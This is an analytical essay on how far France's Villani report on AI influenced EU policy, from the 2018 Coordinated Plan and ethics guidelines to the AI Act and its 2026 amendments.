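French officials could have pushed for the sandbox and autonomy wording during the six months of meetings, and this seems more plausible than French influence during the hurried weeks before the April communication. But officials from 27 other member states also attended, and none of the wording is unusual enough to identify its source.

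Franco-German influence is easier to trace in funding for breakthrough innovation. At Meseberg, France and Germany called for a swift EU pilot scheme. The European Council took up the idea later in June, and the Commission wrote in the Coordinated Plan that it was responding to that call. The Commission set aside €100 million for 2019–2020 for high-risk projects in fields such as human-centred AI. This is good evidence of Franco-German influence but weaker evidence of the Villani Report's, because Macron had announced his innovation agency before the report came out, and the Commission didn't adopt the report's focus on transport.

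### What coordination achieved

The Commission updated the plan in 2021, the year it proposed the AI Act. The European Court of Auditors (2024) then examined whether the Commission was carrying out the plan effectively. Its audit covered 2018 to 2023 and included research funding and support for companies using AI (Pingen, 2024).

The European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU had had little success in developing Europe's AI ecosystem and had not accelerated investment on a par with global leaders. It also found that EU and national measures were badly coordinated, although the plan was meant to coordinate them. The auditors credited the EU for its early work on the risks of AI.

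The EU also spent €600 million less on AI than planned because Horizon Europe, its research programme from 2021, started late, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The shortfall equals more than seven months of the €1 billion a year the Commission had proposed. The auditors also found that the Commission lacked an accurate overview of the AI projects it was funding, which would have made overlaps hard to notice.

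The auditors advised the Commission to reassess its investment targets by 2025, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *The European Union must set national AI investment targets*. Member states largely agreed. In a draft response, they wrote that the 2018 targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" and asked for a new revision of the plan, as Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI and review of European performance criteria* reported. Ministers approved their conclusions in November 2024.

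Coordination didn't deliver the scale that Villani's team wanted. It gave governments a common list of tasks, but they kept control of most of the funding and all the decisions.

France and Germany have pooled more in computing than in any other area. Under EuroHPC, a joint EU supercomputing programme, Germany and France host Europe's first two exascale machines, JUPITER and Alice Recoque, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. France also has one of the EU's new AI Factories, which offer computing power and support, and Germany has two. In 2025 the two countries' research ministries agreed to explore linking the supercomputers into a "virtual AI gigafactory". This cooperation is much closer to the shared infrastructure Villani's team had in mind, but EuroHPC was already under way when the Commission wrote the Coordinated Plan.

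France and Germany are still collecting proposals on industrial policy. French and German companies and research institutes began a dialogue in January 2025, according to Fraunhofer's *Franco-German AI Executives' Dialogue*. Their recommendations to both governments for a "sovereign and competitive" European AI ecosystem, delivered in April 2026, are in Inria's *French-German Executive's Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry* (2026).

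Villani's team hoped for a European agency for disruptive innovation, but Germany created a national one, SPRIND. In 2025, France was still setting up a task force to consider new ways of supporting such innovation. That October, economists urged the two countries to create a joint agency modelled on DARPA and build an AI gigafactory together, according to Wired-Gov's *The Priorities of a New Franco-German Covenant*.

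## From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The EU had little power to make governments pool their money or companies share their data, but it could regulate, and it eventually regulated the risks of AI. Several of the Villani report's ethics proposals resemble provisions of the AI Act, but Villani's team did not ask for an AI law. They observed that governments write laws much more slowly than engineers write code, and they thought the GDPR and France's 1978 data protection law had already established that organisations are liable for the damage their systems cause.

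### The report's ethics proposals

The team's first concern was "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can explain. In a traditional program, someone writes a rule that refuses loans to applicants below a certain income, and anyone can check whether the rule applied. A deep learning system sets hundreds of thousands or millions of internal values from examples, so it's almost impossible to trace a refusal through them. Villani and colleagues wanted public money for research into more understandable models, interfaces that make results clearer, and what people accept as an explanation. They openly took this list from DARPA, which was already funding 13 projects on explainable AI.

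The Villani report also recommended that certified public experts audit algorithms. An auditor wouldn't always need the source code. To check whether a recruitment site treats men and women equally, for example, the auditor could submit large numbers of male and female CVs with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. The authorities could force the company to open an interface for such tests. The results would count as evidence in court, where outside observation of an algorithm often isn't enough.

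The third proposal was a discrimination impact assessment. EU law already required organisations to assess how some data processing affected privacy, and the team wanted AI developers to do the same for discrimination. Developers would assess their own systems, correct any problems, and show their work if inspected. They would not need permission in advance. The team suggested that France develop free software for these assessments with the EU or willing member states.

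The report also called for ethics courses for engineers and AI researchers, and for a national ethics committee on digital technology, modelled on the one France had created for health and life sciences in 1983. France set up a pilot committee in December 2019.

Villani's team set aside AI's "existential threats" to humanity as "purely speculative" and focused on the everyday algorithms that affect people's access to jobs, credit and information.

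### What the EU already had

On 16 February 2017, almost seven months before Villani's mission began, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on liability and called for a European agency for robotics and AI and a code of conduct for engineers. It also held that when AI helps make a decision that substantially affects someone's life, people should always be able to get the reasons for it.

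The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups in the EU, issued an opinion on AI in May 2017. Its author, Catelijne Muller, called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI, a code of ethics, and standards for testing and monitoring AI systems. In March 2018, the European Group on Ethics proposed nine principles, including human dignity and sustainability, and called for a common ethical and legal framework.

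The European Commission mentioned the work of all three bodies in its April communication. Parliament's resolution alone shows that the EU was interested in explainable decisions and ethical engineers before Villani started work, so he can't be the origin of either idea in EU policy.

An earlier statement by the European Group on Ethics also weakens the best evidence that the Commission borrowed from the Villani report, which is that both the report and the Commission's April communication link knowing whether you're dealing with a machine to being able to reach a human. The group had already written that human dignity requires people to know whether they are interacting with a machine or another human being, and the Commission used almost the same words. The Commission's passage on the ethics guidelines also cites the group's statement and not the report. Of the two linked ideas, only being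 able to reach a human still suggests that the Commission borrowed from Villani.

### The expert group and its guidelines

The Commission asked its expert group to write ethics guidelines. The group's 52 members came from technology companies, NGOs and universities, according to *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. They included CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who took seriously the risks that Villani's team had set aside.

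Another member was Yann Bonnet, secretary general of the French Digital Council and one of the six experts who had worked with Villani. The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list him at the first meeting, on 27 June. His membership is the clearest personal link between the Villani report and EU policy. Other members, including Nozha Boujemaa of Inria and Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University, worked for French institutions, and the French data protection authority sent an observer.

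However, membership in a group of 52 did not guarantee influence, and the EU's own sources were at least as well represented. Muller was also a member, as was Joanna Goodey of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and the European Group on Ethics presented its statement at the first meeting.

The expert group published a draft on 18 December 2018, and the consultation brought in more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). In the final version of 8 April 2019, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust (the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019)). The experts turned this into seven requirements:

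- people can oversee the system and still make their own choices
- it works reliably, resists attacks and has a fallback if something goes wrong
- it keeps personal data private and relies on good data
- users know that they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation of its decisions
- it doesn't discriminate, and people with disabilities can use it
- its developers consider the effects on society and the environment
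- somebody answers for the results, and auditors can check them

The European Commission endorsed the requirements the same day and wrote that the guidelines built "in particular" on the work of the European Group on Ethics and the Fundamental Rights Agency. Its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) included Muller's phrase "human-in-command" in a summary of the options for human oversight. It also recommended audits and impact assessments, but didn't mention Villani.

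At least one other member, Renda, knew the Villani report. His *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for the Brussels think tank CEPS, listed it among "government manifestos" on AI, alongside the Montréal Declaration and the European Group on Ethics' statement. Renda thought the draft guidelines relied too much on principles from bioethics. Villani's team had also drawn on bioethics, but only as a model for a committee. Renda wanted the Commission to go beyond another list of principles and identify which uses of AI it should prohibit.

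The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, also a member, had worked on "red lines" that AI should never cross. He complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had weakened them under pressure from industry, and he called the result "ethics washing".

### Why guidelines gave way to law

The guidelines were not legally binding. *The Ethics Guidelines*, a briefing from FERMA, a federation of European risk managers, reported that in mid-2019 the Commission still intended to be cautious about regulation and to proceed sector by sector.

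That July, Ursula von der Leyen needed the European Parliament's votes to become president of the Commission, and promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. She won by nine votes. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020, within the deadline, but it only set out options for a law and invited comments.

The white paper gave two reasons for legislation. More than 350 organisations had tested the expert group's checklist, and their feedback showed that existing law in many sectors didn't specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission also feared that countries would write incompatible rules of their own, which would split the single market. It pointed to Germany, where an official commission wanted binding rules, and to Denmark and Malta, which were introducing their own labels or certificates.

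The second reason probably mattered more than it sounds, because the EU has no general power to legislate on ethics but can harmonise national rules that hinder trade.

### Where the risk tiers came from

The AI Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses. The Commission had the basic idea by April 2019, when it wrote that a system suggesting an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose cancer. In June the expert group recommended risk-based rules, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*.

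Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel advising the federal government, proposed the most detailed model in October 2019. It sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by the harm they could do. Systems at the lowest level would need no special rules. Those at higher levels would face progressively stricter duties, from disclosure to licensing and continuous supervision, and governments would ban those at the top.

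The Commission cited this scheme in its white paper but proposed a simpler one with two levels of risk. A system would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. Healthcare is a risky sector, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system usually isn't dangerous enough to need a new law. The German government objected that two levels were too crude.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 was closer to the German model. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists four risk levels: banned, high, limited, and minimal or none. High-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The Commission may not have copied Germany, since EU law had long sorted medical devices into risk classes, but a cited German scheme is much stronger evidence of influence than anything connecting the tiers to Villani.

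Villani's team proposed no such tiers. They did suggest considering whether machines should never take over some decisions, and protecting those decisions immediately. They also warned about software that predicts crime, citing an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending and was biased against black defendants. The AI Act now bans some predictions of individual criminal behaviour. But in 2021 the Commission had classed such systems as high-risk rather than banning them, and Parliament pushed for the ban in 2023.

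### Three provisions that look familiar

Of the Act's provisions, the fundamental rights impact assessment most closely matches a proposal in the Villani report. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, they must identify who could be harmed and how to respond if harm occurs. The Villani report proposed a narrower assessment, covering only discrimination, to be done by the people who create AI rather than those who use it.

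Both assessments draw on the GDPR, which explains their similarity better than direct borrowing does. Villani's team named the GDPR's privacy assessment as their model, and under the Act an organisation can build on a privacy assessment it has already done. Bonnet was present when the expert group recommended a fundamental rights assessment in 2019, but so was an official from the Fundamental Rights Agency. The Commission left the assessment out of its 2021 proposal, and Parliament added it during the negotiations.

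Conformity assessment under the AI Act is less similar to the Villani report's audits than it may appear. The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Most providers check their own systems if these aren't part of regulated products, but an outside body must assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. The EU has used this method for goods such as toys and machinery since the 1980s, so the Commission could have adopted it without the Villani report.

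The audits proposed in the Villani Report would mostly happen after the fact, when a regulator or court had a reason to look. The Act similarly lets authorities that protect fundamental rights demand a provider's documents and, if those aren't enough, ask for technical tests of the system. This is quite close to what the report proposed for France's Defender of Rights, a public ombudsman. However, the EU's product rules already provided for inspections after sale.

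The UK's financial regulator opened a regulatory sandbox in 2016, and governments around the world copied it. In the Villani report, sandboxes combined relaxed rules, help with legal obligations, and resources for testing. The AI Act mainly offers the legal help and testing resources. Firms that follow the supervisors' guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, and some may reuse personal data for projects in the public interest, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. On sandboxes, the Act is further from the Villani report than the Coordinated Plan was.

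### Ethics specialists and business specialists

Antoine Petit, head of the French national research agency CNRS, objected to the emphasis on ethics on the day Macron presented the French AI strategy. "Let's not become ethics specialists while the Chinese and Americans become business specialists," he told the conference, as European Scientist reported. The economist Philippe Silberzahn argued that people can only work out the ethics of AI by building it, so a country that starts with ethics will end up watching others develop it.

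The usual reply is that trust helps AI products sell. Villani's team warned that discrimination by algorithms could turn the public against AI and hold back its development. In 2019 the Commission called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" and hoped that European companies would become known for trustworthy products, as they already were for safe ones. Köszegi (2019), writing in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* as a member of that group, said that Europe had to find its "unique selling proposition" in AI.

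This reply is plausible for a hospital buying diagnostic software, because the hospital has a lot to lose from a bad product and can demand proof that it works. It is less convincing for a chatbot that anyone can try for free. It also doesn't show that European firms would gain most, since American and Chinese firms can sell compliant products in Europe too. Petit's objection has a weakness as well. Europe was behind in private investment before it had any AI law, so regulation can't be the original cause.

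### France and the foundation models

By 2023 the French government was making much the same argument as Petit. The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to cover foundation models, large systems that other companies adapt for many purposes. France had a promising developer of these models in Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that year. Cédric O, a former digital minister who was advising the company, campaigned against strict rules.

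In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. Critics replied that a small firm adapting a model can't fix a fault that only the model's developer can see.

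The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December 2023. The rules set some requirements for all developers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for open-source models, and more for developers of the most powerful models. Macron complained a few days later that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". France withheld its support until February 2024, when all 27 member states endorsed the text. France had secured lighter rules than Parliament's supporters of regulation wanted, but not the self-regulation it had asked for.

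Villani had no vote on this. He broke with Macron's party in 2020 and lost his seat in the French parliament in 2022. The government's position partly matched his report, which had also preferred self-assessment to prior approval. But his team wanted outside audits that would stand up in court, and a code of conduct without penalties is much weaker.

France then began to push for a delay. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Macron promised simpler rules and said that Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world. On 18 November, at a summit in Berlin, France and Germany called for a 12-month postponement of the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed a delay the next day, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its plans had already leaked, so the declaration in Berlin didn't cause the proposal, although earlier French and German pressure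 may well have contributed. Sweden's prime minister and dozens of large companies had also asked for a pause.

There was also a practical case for delay. The easiest way for companies to show they comply is to follow official technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these in April and August 2025. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has since updated.

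### The Act in December 2026

The European Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said they would help companies while keeping the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Member states gave final approval on 29 June. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, by 16 months, four more than France and Germany had requested in Berlin.

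The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | First eight bans, including social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
| August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox |
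| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Under the amendments, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission can instead add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules. This matters for factory robots, a field where Villani's team thought France and Germany could lead.

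Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only give the EU more time. This is a little harsh, given the machinery exemption, but most high-risk duties are unchanged except that they start later.

The impact assessments, conformity assessments and sandboxes that most resemble Villani's proposals are still to come, but the rules for general-purpose models, which France fought hardest, are already in force. They require developers of the most advanced models to address risks including loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Villani's team had excluded such concerns from their report.
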